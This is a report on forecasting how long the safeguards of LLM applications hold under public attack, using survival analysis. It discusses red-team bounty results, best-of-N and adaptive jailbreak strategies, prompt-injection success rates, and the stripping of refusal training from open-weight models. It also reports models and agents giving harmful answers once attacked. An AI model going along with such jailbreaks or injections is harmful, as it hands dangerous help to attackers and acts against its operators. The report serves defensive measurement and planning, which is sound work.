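# Forecasting how long the defences of LLM applications survive public attack

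## What it means for a defence to survive

LLM applications, such as chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents, are products that run on a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. The company that offers an application, its operator, forbids some uses of it, such as getting help with breaking into computers or obtaining refunds outside the company's policy. A defence is any measure that stops the application from doing what the operator forbids. Once the application is open to the public, some people try to get past its defences, and skilled attackers usually succeed. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that attacks leading models to find their weak points, had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

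Forecasting a defence's lifetime means estimating the probability that it still holds after a given time in public use. Two forecasters who agree on every fact can still give very different answers if they disagree about what counts as failure or measure time in different units, so this section starts by defining both.

### Defences and the ways past them

Operators usually combine several defences. The first is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Operators then add instructions in the prompt, a text that precedes every conversation ("discuss only travel bookings"). These instructions are very easy to change, but the model receives them alongside the attacker's text and may follow the attacker's instead. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that score what the user sends or what the main model writes, and block anything that scores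 above a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that uses one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's output.

Account bans and identity checks target the attacker, who has to get a new account after losing one. Limits on what the model may do are enforced outside the model, so if ordinary code caps refunds at £50, no prompt can obtain a £500 refund.

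Whether a defence survives also depends on upkeep. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that pays for reports of new attacks and updates its models against them every 24 hours. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* calls such measures maintenance safeguards. Because they change the target while people are attacking it, a forecast has to cover how the operator maintains the defence as well as the software. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download and run them and the developer cannot patch those copies.

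A bypass is any success in getting past a defence. A jailbreak is a bypass by the user, whose input makes the model answer a request it was meant to refuse. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across most forbidden requests to a given system. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email that the model reads while working, and the model then acts against its user or operator.

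An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs against a particular defence, and it matters more to a forecast than any fixed list of known attacks. In automated tests, a model protected by the classifiers of Sharma and colleagues refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of training, against 14% for the model alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who later attacked a system of the same general design found four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours of work each. Members of the public learn from their failed attempts, so they will find the attacks that such a defence misses.

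### Five possible endings

Suppose a travel agency launches an assistant that answers questions, reads customers' emails and issues small refunds. Five hours later, a customer gets it to write a rude poem about the agency, which is the first bypass of any kind. On day 12, a researcher finds a single method that works for most of what the agency forbids, the first universal jailbreak, and reports it privately. On day 40, someone else finds the same method and posts it to a forum, which is public release. By day 55, fraudsters are using it to collect a hundred improper refunds a week, the level the agency has set as its threshold for wide use. The agency blocks the method four days later. It has also set itself a limit of 14 days for stopping any method in use, and it meets that limit until day 365, when it fails to stop one method in time, which counts as a failure to repair.

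Depending on what counts as failure, the assistant's defences lasted five hours, 12 days, 40 days, 55 days or a year. The agency's press office will care about the poem, and its finance director about the refunds. Where a single answer to the wrong person could do great harm, the defences may already have failed once someone privately discovers a way past them.

These endings do not always come in this order. In May 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for the previous model worked on the new one without modification. The jailbreak was therefore already public and unrepaired when the new model launched. Serious harm can come long after discovery. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears, and the risk took about three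 months to cross their threshold, because a novice needs a long time to carry out a dangerous project even with help. The parameters were illustrative, but the lag is a good reason to forecast discovery and wide use separately.

A dispute in 2026 was over which event counts as the end of a defence's survival. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. The defences therefore lasted at most three days by the first-bypass definition. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the finding as minor and adds that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak by 30 June.

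Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that a narrow jailbreak does not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, but conceded that universal jailbreaks will probably be found eventually. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the administration took the jailbreak report more seriously, and officials said it came from a "highly credible trusted partner". The paper also says that UK AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic could still say that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, because "universal" has no fixed threshold. Sharma and colleagues require success on "the vast majority" of queries in one domain, while Cunningham and colleagues count only attacks that answer all eight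 of their test questions.

A forecaster can avoid the word "serious" by naming a level of severity. Anthropic has drafted a scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4 that scores how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many tasks the method works on, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easily others can get it. CNAS proposes similar axes and adds depth, meaning whether the method keeps working through long conversations and multi-step work. "The first bypass at CJS-3 or above" is a much better forecasting question than "the first serious jailbreak", but the same bypass can fall below the threshold as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before any other tool could would have rated as severe then, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

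### Three clocks

Lifetimes also need a unit, which can be attempts, attacker-hours or calendar time since launch. An attempt is one input that an attacker sends, and an attacker-hour is one hour of one person's work on getting past the defence.

Attempts, attacker-hours and calendar time accumulate at very different rates. Attackers made 198,000 attempts on the final system of Cunningham and colleagues in over 1,700 hours, or about two a minute. A script sending one attempt a second would make as many in 55 hours. A hundred people each giving an hour a day would reach 1,700 attacker-hours in 17 days, while ten people each giving an hour a week would take more than three years.

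The clocks can even disagree about which of two defences is stronger. Cunningham and colleagues compared a single classifier that scores each answer together with its question against a cheaper two-stage version. Attackers found two serious weaknesses in the first over 226,000 queries and five in the second over 569,000. Per thousand queries the rates are practically equal, 0.00885 and 0.00878. By the hour they are not: weaknesses in the two-stage version took 33 hours to find on average, which was less than for the single classifier. (Two finds and five finds are very few, and the questions and bounty terms changed between the tests, so neither comparison deserves much weight.)

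Tests before release usually measure how long a defence survives in attempts or attacker-hours, but the operator has to plan in days. Converting to days requires a guess about how many people will attack and how hard, so the operator can't plan from a forecast of "about 2,000 attacker-hours" alone.

### Survival has to be useful

A defence counts as surviving only while the application stays within stated limits on false refusals (legitimate requests that the defence blocks), delay and cost. Without these limits, an assistant that refuses every request or has been switched off would count as surviving, because attackers could never bypass its defence.

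A defence's record against attack should therefore be read alongside its refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their classifiers, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours. But that version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. Adding their improved version to a model raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%, but that version had faced only automated tests. The 2026 successor combined a refusal rate of 0.05% with 1,700 hours of attack in which nobody found a universal jailbreak.

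The travel agency might set its limits at one legitimate request in 200 refused, one second of extra delay and a quarter more computing cost. If it exceeds any of these limits to stay ahead of attackers, the defence's useful lifetime ends that day, even if no attack has succeeded. Tightening a defence nearly always has a drawback of this kind. Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The days from 12 June to 1 July, when the public could not use the model, do not count towards its survival time.

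### Survival function, hazard and censoring

Three ideas from the statistical study of lifetimes, such as those of patients or machine parts, apply directly to defences. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that nobody has bypassed the defence by time t. It starts at 100% and can only fall. The hazard at time t is the rate at which attackers bypass defences that have survived until then. An observation is censored if it ended before anyone bypassed the defence, so it gives only a lower limit on the defence's lifetime.

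The table follows 100 invented applications for five months. "Bypass" here means whichever ending the forecaster has chosen.

| Month | Unbypassed and under watch at start | Bypassed during month | Watching stopped at month's end | Hazard for the month | Survival at month's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 60 | 15 | 5 | 25% | 45% |
| 3 | 40 | 8 | 2 | 20% | 36% |
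| 4 | 30 | 3 | 7 | 10% | 32% |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 10% | 29% |

Each month's hazard is the number of bypasses divided by the number of applications still intact at the start of that month. Survival is the previous month's survival multiplied by the share of those applications that got through the current month. In month 2, for example, survival is 60% × 75% = 45%. Survival drops below 50% during month 2, so half of all the defences have been bypassed by some point in that month.

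Fourteen applications dropped out before the fifth month, perhaps because their operators closed them. Excluding them gives a five-month survival rate of 21%, while counting them as survivors gives 32%. The table's method includes each one for as long as it was observed, which gives 29%.

The hazard would fall even if no defence changed, because attackers would break the weak ones first and the stronger ones would remain. The falling hazard therefore doesn't show that defences harden with age, though they may.

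The method also assumes that observation stops for reasons unrelated to the risk of a jailbreak, which was not true of Fable 5. Its first public release ended after three days because somebody had found a lesser bypass, and this cut short the observation of its time to a universal jailbreak. If operators tend to withdraw systems just when attackers are making progress, the remaining records will overstate how long defences last.

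Most of the encouraging figures in this field are censored observations, meaning that testing ended before the defence failed. The 1,700 hours reported by Cunningham and colleagues are a lower limit on the effort those particular attackers would have needed to find a universal jailbreak. In their test of the two-stage version, the bounty participants found no universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

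### Who attacks

People attack LLM applications for different reasons. Hobbyists do it for fun and status, and tend to show off what they find. Researchers, like the Amazon team, write reports, and have more reason to publish them if no lab will accept them. Most labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, though Anthropic now accepts them for Fable 5, without payment. Bounty hunters work for prizes, up to $15,000 in the contest that Sharma and colleagues ran, and usually on the operator's terms.

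Fraudsters want a cheap method that keeps working, so they have a strong incentive to keep it secret. Sellers also want secrecy, because they can no longer sell a method once it becomes public. In a hypothetical example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer buys jailbreaks on black markets before a novice can afford them.

These motives affect whether and when a bypass becomes known. A hobbyist may post one on a forum the same evening, while a fraudster's shows up weeks later in the accounts, if at all. A defence's recorded lifetime therefore ends at the first bypass that somebody noticed, and its true lifetime is often shorter. The person who finds a bypass may also not be the one who uses it. Clymer and colleagues expect that after release many people with no wish to do harm will look for jailbreaks and share them, and that others will use them.

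## From one attacker's chance to a crowd's

If one skilled person would need about 2,200 hours, on average, to get past the travel agency's defences, a thousand such people could put in those hours during the first afternoon. Forecasting a crowd's success from one attacker's chance takes fairly little mathematics, but the forecast depends heavily on what the attackers' chances have in common.

### A crowd with a known rate

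Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which one attacker finds bypasses, per hour of work. If this rate is constant, the probability that the attacker has found nothing after t hours is e^(−λt). The defence survives a crowd of N independent attackers only if every one of them fails, so their probabilities multiply:

S(t) = e^(−Nλt)

The crowd's chance of success depends only on the number of attacker-hours, which is the crowd's size N times its working time t, so a thousand people working for one hour are as dangerous as one person working for a thousand hours. If the crowd grows or shrinks, the running total of attacker-hours replaces Nt.

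At one bypass per 2,200 hours, a lone attacker has an even chance of success after 1,525 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. A thousand attackers together have the same chance after an hour and a half. Extending that to a month would require a defence nearly 500 times as hard to bypass.

### Differences in skill and doubts about the defence

Attackers differ in skill, and nobody knows λ exactly before launch. These are separate problems, but they are easy to confuse because forecasters can describe both with the same distribution. The usual choice for an unknown rate is the gamma distribution, which leads to short formulas. It has parameters a and b, and its mean is a/b. For a given mean, the rates vary more when a is smaller.

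If attackers differ in skill, each one has a λ of their own, drawn from this distribution. The chance that a randomly chosen attacker fails for t hours works out at (b/(b+t))^a. For N attackers with independent skills, the survival function is

S(t) = (b/(b+t))^(aN)

Now suppose that the attackers are equally good and the doubt is about how weak the defence is. A single λ then applies to everybody, and the forecaster has to average e^(−Nλt) over its possible values:

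S(t) = (b/(b+Nt))^a

The two formulas are identical for one attacker but soon diverge for a thousand, so the operator cannot tell from an experiment with a single tester which situation applies. The table uses a = 1 and b = 2,200 hours, which keeps the average rate at one bypass per 2,200 hours.

| Hours since launch | Everyone has the same known rate | Attackers differ in skill | Nobody knows how weak the defence is |
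|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.02 |

Differences in skill hardly matter here because they average out over a thousand people, even when skill is very unequal. With a = 0.01 and b = 22, the average rate is unchanged, but only about one attacker in 25 is better than average. The defence's chance of surviving ten hours is then 0.02, still close to the figure for identical attackers. Unequal skill matters more in small tests. A test with 20 people drawn from that crowd would have a 45% chance of including nobody better than average, and could make the defence look far stronger than it is.

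Uncertainty about the defence's strength doesn't average out across a thousand attackers, because they all face the same defence. The 0.18 probability therefore describes the forecaster's knowledge. Of 100 defences that looked alike before launch, about 18 would survive ten hours, and those would mostly be the strong ones. If a defence does survive ten hours, the forecaster should lower its expected rate from one bypass per 2,200 attacker-hours to one per 12,200, even though the defence itself hasn't changed.

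The forecast also has a longer tail. Median survival rises only from about 1.5 hours to 2.2, while the time by which 90% of defences have fallen rises from five hours to twenty. With a = 1 the mean lifetime is infinite because a few very strong defences dominate it, so a forecaster should quote the median and a range, never the mean.

### What a test without a bypass rules out

A test that ends without a bypass puts an upper limit on λ, though it can't determine λ itself. The chance of no bypass in T hours of testing is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is almost exactly 3. Any rate above 3/T would therefore produce at least one bypass in more than 95% of such tests. Statisticians call this 95% upper limit of 3/T the rule of three.

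Cunningham and colleagues' testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours, so the upper limit on the discovery rate is 3/1,700 per hour, or one every 567 hours. If the public spends 10,000 hours a week on attacks, the test is compatible with up to about 18 discoveries a week, but also with none for years.

A year of public attack comes to 520,000 hours. To show at the same confidence that the public would find no more than one bypass a year on average, the testers would need 1.56 million hours without a bypass. That equals three years of public attack and is over 900 times what they had. Even at a rate of one bypass a year, the chance of getting through a year without one is only 37%. To bound the yearly chance of any bypass at 5%, the testers would need about 30 million hours without a bypass.

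Turning the rule of three's limit into a forecast requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. A forecaster who regards all rates as equally likely beforehand can use the formula for an unknown defence with a = 1 and b = 1,700, which gives a 15% chance of surviving the first 10,000 public hours. Another common assumption gives more weight to very low rates by setting a to 0.5, which raises the chance to 38%. The forecaster has to choose between these assumptions using the record of similar defences, because the test can't show which is better.

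The calculation also treats an hour of testing as equivalent to an hour of public attack. This can be badly wrong, because a model that resists an attack in one setting may not resist it in another. Prompt-injection tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, are an example. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that one attack failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the success rate there is 1.5% per attempt. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

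The same caution applies to failed attacks by the public. The software developer Willison (2026) discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts by members of the public. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of such attempts is one in 2,000. As Willison pointed out, this does not guarantee that the assistant would withstand a more sophisticated attacker.

### Repeating the same request

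Because a model's answers vary at random, an attacker may succeed just by repeating a request. Counting attempts instead of hours isolates this effect. In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) sent 60 harmful requests to each of three small models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. He repeated each request word for word in a fresh conversation until the model complied, up to ten times, and treated requests that failed all ten times as censored.

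| Model | Requests still unanswered after 5 tries | After 10 tries | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 0.90 | roughly constant |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.57 | 0.48 | falling |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.97 | 0.93 | roughly constant |

These survival rates are for individual requests. Under the first-bypass definition, none of the three models survived five tries, because each had answered at least one of the 60 requests by then.

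Phi-3 Mini's hazard probably started high and then fell for the same reason as among the 100 invented applications: the easy requests, including most of those asking for misinformation, succeeded first. Topol instead interprets the high early hazard as a window in which the model's safeguards weaken, and suggests that resetting the conversation might help. But the experiment already reset the conversation before every try, so earlier tries couldn't have weakened the safeguards. The "roughly constant" hazards of the other two models are based on six and four successes, too few to show much about how the hazard changed over successive tries. The judge, another language model, also agreed with human labels in only 76.5% of cases when Topol checked it on separate data, so a few wrong verdicts could change the shape of those curves.

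The experiment measures how much an attacker gains from the randomness of the model's answers. It can't show how long these models would last against an adaptive attacker. Even with survival of 0.93 after ten identical tries, a model could fail on the second try against someone who rewrites the request. Even random changes to the request help the attacker. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) compared 500 identical repeats with 500 randomly altered versions of the same requests. On the strongest text models of the time, the altered versions succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests.

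### Why success over many tries can follow a power law

In the same 2024 work, Hughes and colleagues had a program send up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 41% of the requests within 100 tries and to 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o did so for 89% within 10,000. These models are now old, so the percentages are out of date, but the shape of the curve is still useful to forecasters.

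On most models, the share of requests that kept failing shrank slowly, by about the same factor each time the number of tries rose tenfold. More exactly, this pattern, called a power law, held for the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is close to the failure rate once most requests have succeeded. Hughes and colleagues used it to predict text results at 10,000 tries from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

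This is odd, because independent tries at a single request shouldn't produce a power law. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that k tries all fail is (1−p)^k. That falls exponentially, by the same factor with each try, and so eventually much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found in the data that failures on each individual request did fall exponentially, and that the power law appeared only in the average over requests.

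An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose half of all requests succeed on 10% of tries, a quarter on 1%, an eighth on 0.1%, and so on. The share that has still not succeeded is 65% after 10 tries, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. For any one request, the chance of not yet having succeeded falls exponentially with the number of tries. But with each tenfold increase in tries, most of one group succeeds, leaving a harder group about half the size. The share of all requests that has not succeeded therefore roughly halves each time, which is a power law.

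Schaeffer and colleagues proved the general version. If the density of requests with success chance p is proportional to p^(c−1) close to p = 0, failures averaged over all requests fall in proportion to k^(−c). Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the average implies a tail of very hard requests whose density has this form. Their result explains an exception in the 2024 data. Failures on Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded against that model within the permitted number of tries, so it had no such tail.

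For large Nt, the formula for a crowd facing an unknown defence is close to (b/Nt)^a, a power law with exponent a. It arises in the same way as the earlier result, except that the forecaster averages over the possible strengths of the defence instead of over requests of different difficulty. In both averages, the hard cases make up most of what survives.

Results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how large the error can be when a forecaster ignores this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figure for ten would be 38%, which is close to the reported result, but the figure for a hundred would be 99%, which is far too high. The gamma formula, which allows for varied difficulty,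 reduces the error but still predicts 85% for a hundred attempts when fitted to the first two figures.

Better methods fit the whole distribution of difficulty across requests. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the success chances of different requests with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. From 100 tries per request, they predicted success at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The error was 12.04 points for a simple method that assumed each request's true success rate equalled its observed rate, and so treated a request with no success in 100 tries as impossible. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attack program did better than random variation on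 the first try, but random variation was ahead by the fifteenth. A test with only a few tries can therefore mislead a defender about which attack is the greater threat.

Researchers disagree about how far such curves can be extended. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no clean power law and that the exponent drifts upwards as tries accumulate. If so, a fixed power law overstates how safe the hardest requests are after many tries. Biroli's five-parameter model, fitted to at most 100 variations per request, predicted results at 10,000 on open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. It also offers an explanation for reports that the power law eventually gives way to an exponential. Any finite test set has a hardest request, and once only that one is left, the curve follows its exponential decline. The change would then come from the size of the test set, so an operator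 shouldn't expect to see it at the same point in public use. The disagreement matters little over the tenfold extrapolation that Feng and colleagues tested, but it matters a lot when extrapolating from a thousand tries to a billion.

Averages over requests also answer a slightly different question from the operator's. For a first-bypass forecast, it is enough that one query out of everybody's succeeds. If query i succeeds with probability p_i, the chance of at least one success among n queries is

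1 − (1−p_1)(1−p_2)…(1−p_n)

If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 50,000 chance of success, there is an 86% chance that at least one succeeds. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate this risk before launch. They measure each query's success probability in a small test, then extrapolate from the ten highest to estimate how high the probabilities would go in a much larger set. Using 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their misuse forecasts. That is a wide margin for an operator choosing between planning for a week and planning for two months, but it is a considerable improvement on a test that found nothing.

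All these methods assume that later tries resemble earlier ones. Jones and colleagues tested attackers who did not adapt, but say that real ones may adjust their queries to the model. Biroli excludes attacks that build on previous answers. The curves are therefore most useful for automated, repetitive attacks, and probably overstate how long a defence will last against people who learn from their failures.

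### Attackers who change their approach

A measure for adaptive attackers must use a unit larger than a single message. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses the strategy. The study tested agents, which are LLM applications that can use tools, on 44 harmful scenarios with four wordings each. One model planned each strategy, and another carried it out in conversation, responding to refusals. The attacker could try up to ten strategies per wording, each lasting at most ten turns.

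They define the time to first jailbreak as the number of the first strategy that completes every step of its plan. If all ten fail, the observation is censored at ten. The discovery curve gives the share of cases in which a jailbreak has occurred by each strategy, so it is one minus the survival function. They call the sum of the curve's ten values Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery. Two agents that each fail in half of all cases would look equally safe by an ordinary success rate, but this score would be 5 for an agent whose failures all come at the first strategy and 0.5 for one whose failures all come at the tenth.

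Talokar and colleagues scored agents from 0 to 100 on how much of the harmful task they completed. The table compares the score from one direct request with the best score from up to five or ten adaptive strategies.

| Agent | One direct request | Up to 5 strategies | Up to 10 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
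| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |

Adaptive attacks doubled the score for some agents and barely changed it for Gemini 3 Flash, so no single multiplier can convert a one-request score into an adaptive one. Part of the increase comes from taking the best of several strategies, which would help even an attacker who learned nothing. For every agent, the first five strategies achieved most of what ten did.

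The framework can also separate the effect of an attacker's characteristics from the difficulty of the task. Talokar and colleagues did this for language, using a model that compares hazards within the same scenario. Urdu attacks on Gemini 3 Flash had 1.18 to 2.08 times the hazard of English ones (95% confidence interval), while Telugu attacks on Qwen3-Next had only 0.44 to 0.74 times the hazard. The same technique could estimate how much an attacker's experience matters if researchers recorded it.

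These curves still describe one automated attacker with a small budget. The planner avoided strategies it had already produced for the same scenario. A thousand strangers would not coordinate like that, and many would start with the same ideas, so scaling the curve up to a crowd would overstate how many different strategies they would try.

### Blocking and delaying many attackers

The analysis so far treats the defence as a single obstacle, but most operators use several. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University studies layered defences for computer networks in general and distinguishes between blocking attackers and delaying them.

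A blocking strategy works as long as at least one layer stops each attempt. If there are n layers and each independently fails with probability p, an attempt gets through them all with probability p^n. The chance of at least one breach in N independent attempts is

L = 1 − (1−p^n)^N

If a defence has ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 0.1%. Keeping the risk that low against a million attempts takes about 25 such layers. Lohn is fairly optimistic about defending against large crowds because 200,000 times as many attempts require only 2.5 times as many layers.

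In a delaying strategy, the defender assumes that every layer will eventually fail and tries to catch the attacker before the last one does. If the defender detects attackers at a rate of r per hour and each layer takes τ (tau) hours to overcome, an attacker passes all n undetected with probability e^(−rτn). That expression replaces p^n in the formula. The number of attackers again has to multiply to cancel out a few extra layers. But if attackers get faster and detection doesn't, τ falls and every layer gives less protection.

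Lohn then lets attackers learn. Once an attacker has broken a layer, it stays broken for that attacker until the defender notices. Breaking all n layers takes n(1−p)/p failed attempts on average. If each attempt goes undetected with probability u, the chance that at least one of N attackers gets all the way through is

L = 1 − (1 − u^(n(1−p)/p))^N

Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 layers. Each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a layer and a 5% chance of detection. The formula gives a breach probability of just under 5%.

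That figure is much too low, because the formula uses the average number of attempts, while with 100,000 attackers the result depends mostly on the few who are luckier than average. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of detection, an attacker gets through a layer undetected about 51% of the time. The chance of getting through all 15 layers is then about one in 22,000, so roughly four or five of the 100,000 attackers should succeed. The probability of at least one breach is about 99%, or about 87% if successful attempts can also be detected. Lohn's broader argument still holds, since 22 layers would bring the risk back below 5%.

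Independent layers are also hard to find in an LLM application. A classifier and the model behind it may both miss the same unfamiliar kind of request. If there is a 1% chance that one method passes every layer, the risk of a breach can't fall below about 1%, however many similar layers the operator adds. As with the unknown defence, adding layers doesn't average out a weakness they all share.

Finally, each attacker in Lohn's model has to break the defences alone. He reasons that attackers would be reluctant to share their progress widely, because the defender could be listening and would repair whatever they had broken. That may be true of fraudsters, but hobbyists often post what they find. If the 100,000 attackers in the example pooled their progress and the defender repaired nothing, they would need only about 300 attempts in total to break all 15 layers.

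## Attacker effort measured before release

The formulas for a crowd of attackers require a rate of discovery. The most direct way to estimate it before launch is to have people attack the system and record how much work each bypass takes. Results so far range from a bypass in ten minutes to no universal jailbreak after more than 1,700 hours. Differences between the defences explain part of that range, and much of the rest comes from who attacked, what they were trying to achieve and how the testers counted.

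### Two ways to count hours

Testers first choose the forbidden requests, the attackers, the access those attackers get and the standard for success. Cunningham and colleagues gave bounty participants eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $35,000 for a method that got the model to answer them. Language models graded each answer against a list of points, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. An attack whose answers passed on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability, whether or not it was universal.

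Participants reported how long they had spent on each successful attack, while the company used activity logs to estimate the total hours worked by all participants. In the test of the final system, the participant who found the only high-risk vulnerability had worked for 30 hours, but all participants together had worked for 1,736. The rate λ is the number of discoveries divided by the total hours, including those of participants who found nothing, so the best estimate here is one discovery per 1,736 hours. A forecaster who used 30 hours instead would expect a thousand such attackers to find a similar weakness in under two minutes, rather than in about an hour and three-quarters.

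The measured effort also depends on what counts as a success, because an attack can get an answer out of a model while making the model less capable. One attack on an older version of the classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49.0%. A test that counted every answer as a success would understate the effort needed for a useful bypass.

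### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

In its December 2025 report, UK AISI measured the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak that got answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Every system it tested had one, but the time needed to find it varied. For requests about biological misuse, the time rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours between two leading systems released six months apart. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

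That is a real improvement, but the 40-fold ratio compares the 10 minutes the expert spent finding and applying a public attack with the 7 hours spent developing a new one. Nobody recorded how long the public attack took to develop. The 7 hours are also a single observation. If a bypass is equally likely in every hour of work, the 95% confidence interval for the average time runs from about 2 to 276 hours.

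Averages across systems would hide even larger differences. Xander Davies gave rough figures in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute. On one model, a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Open-weight models were jailbroken very quickly, since anyone with the weights can easily remove the refusal training and switch off any separate classifiers.

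The travel agency should therefore be wary of using a figure from a developer's safety report. The 5-hour figure is for a category on which companies have spent a lot of money, and improper refunds are unlikely to be in that category. Unless the agency builds its own defences, 10 minutes is probably a better starting point.

Waiting for a more capable model won't help much. UK AISI used data from a public competition to compare models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack. The scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or an encoding that the weaker model monitoring it does not. UK AISI attributes most of the progress in robustness to the work companies put into their safeguards.

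Davies called time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric" and added that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders improve. A defence that took the 2025 team seven hours to break may therefore be stronger than one that took the 2024 team seven hours. A forecast of how long a defence will last still has to be based on the abilities of attackers at the time.

Another option is to measure effort in money, which puts human work and computing on one scale. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In tests under identical conditions in July, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, while the tests ended without a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK institute did manage to jailbreak Fable 5, so a model that withstood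 these tests may still be vulnerable.

### Constitutional Classifiers in two generations

Anthropic ran the longest tests on record. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the first version of their defence, and 183 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants had two months to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An attack counted as successful only if a single method got detailed answers to all ten, so even nine answers would have been recorded as a failure.

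Unlike that version, the 2026 successor had to work at refusal rates a company could accept. Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs in turn: separate classifiers for questions and answers, an exchange classifier that evaluates the two together, a two-stage version of that classifier, and a final system. The final system's first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity while it writes, which takes almost no compute to run.

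| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in compute is very large and almost certain. The refusal figure is also reliable because it comes from a month of real traffic. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so a chemist would probably see more than one refusal in 2,000.

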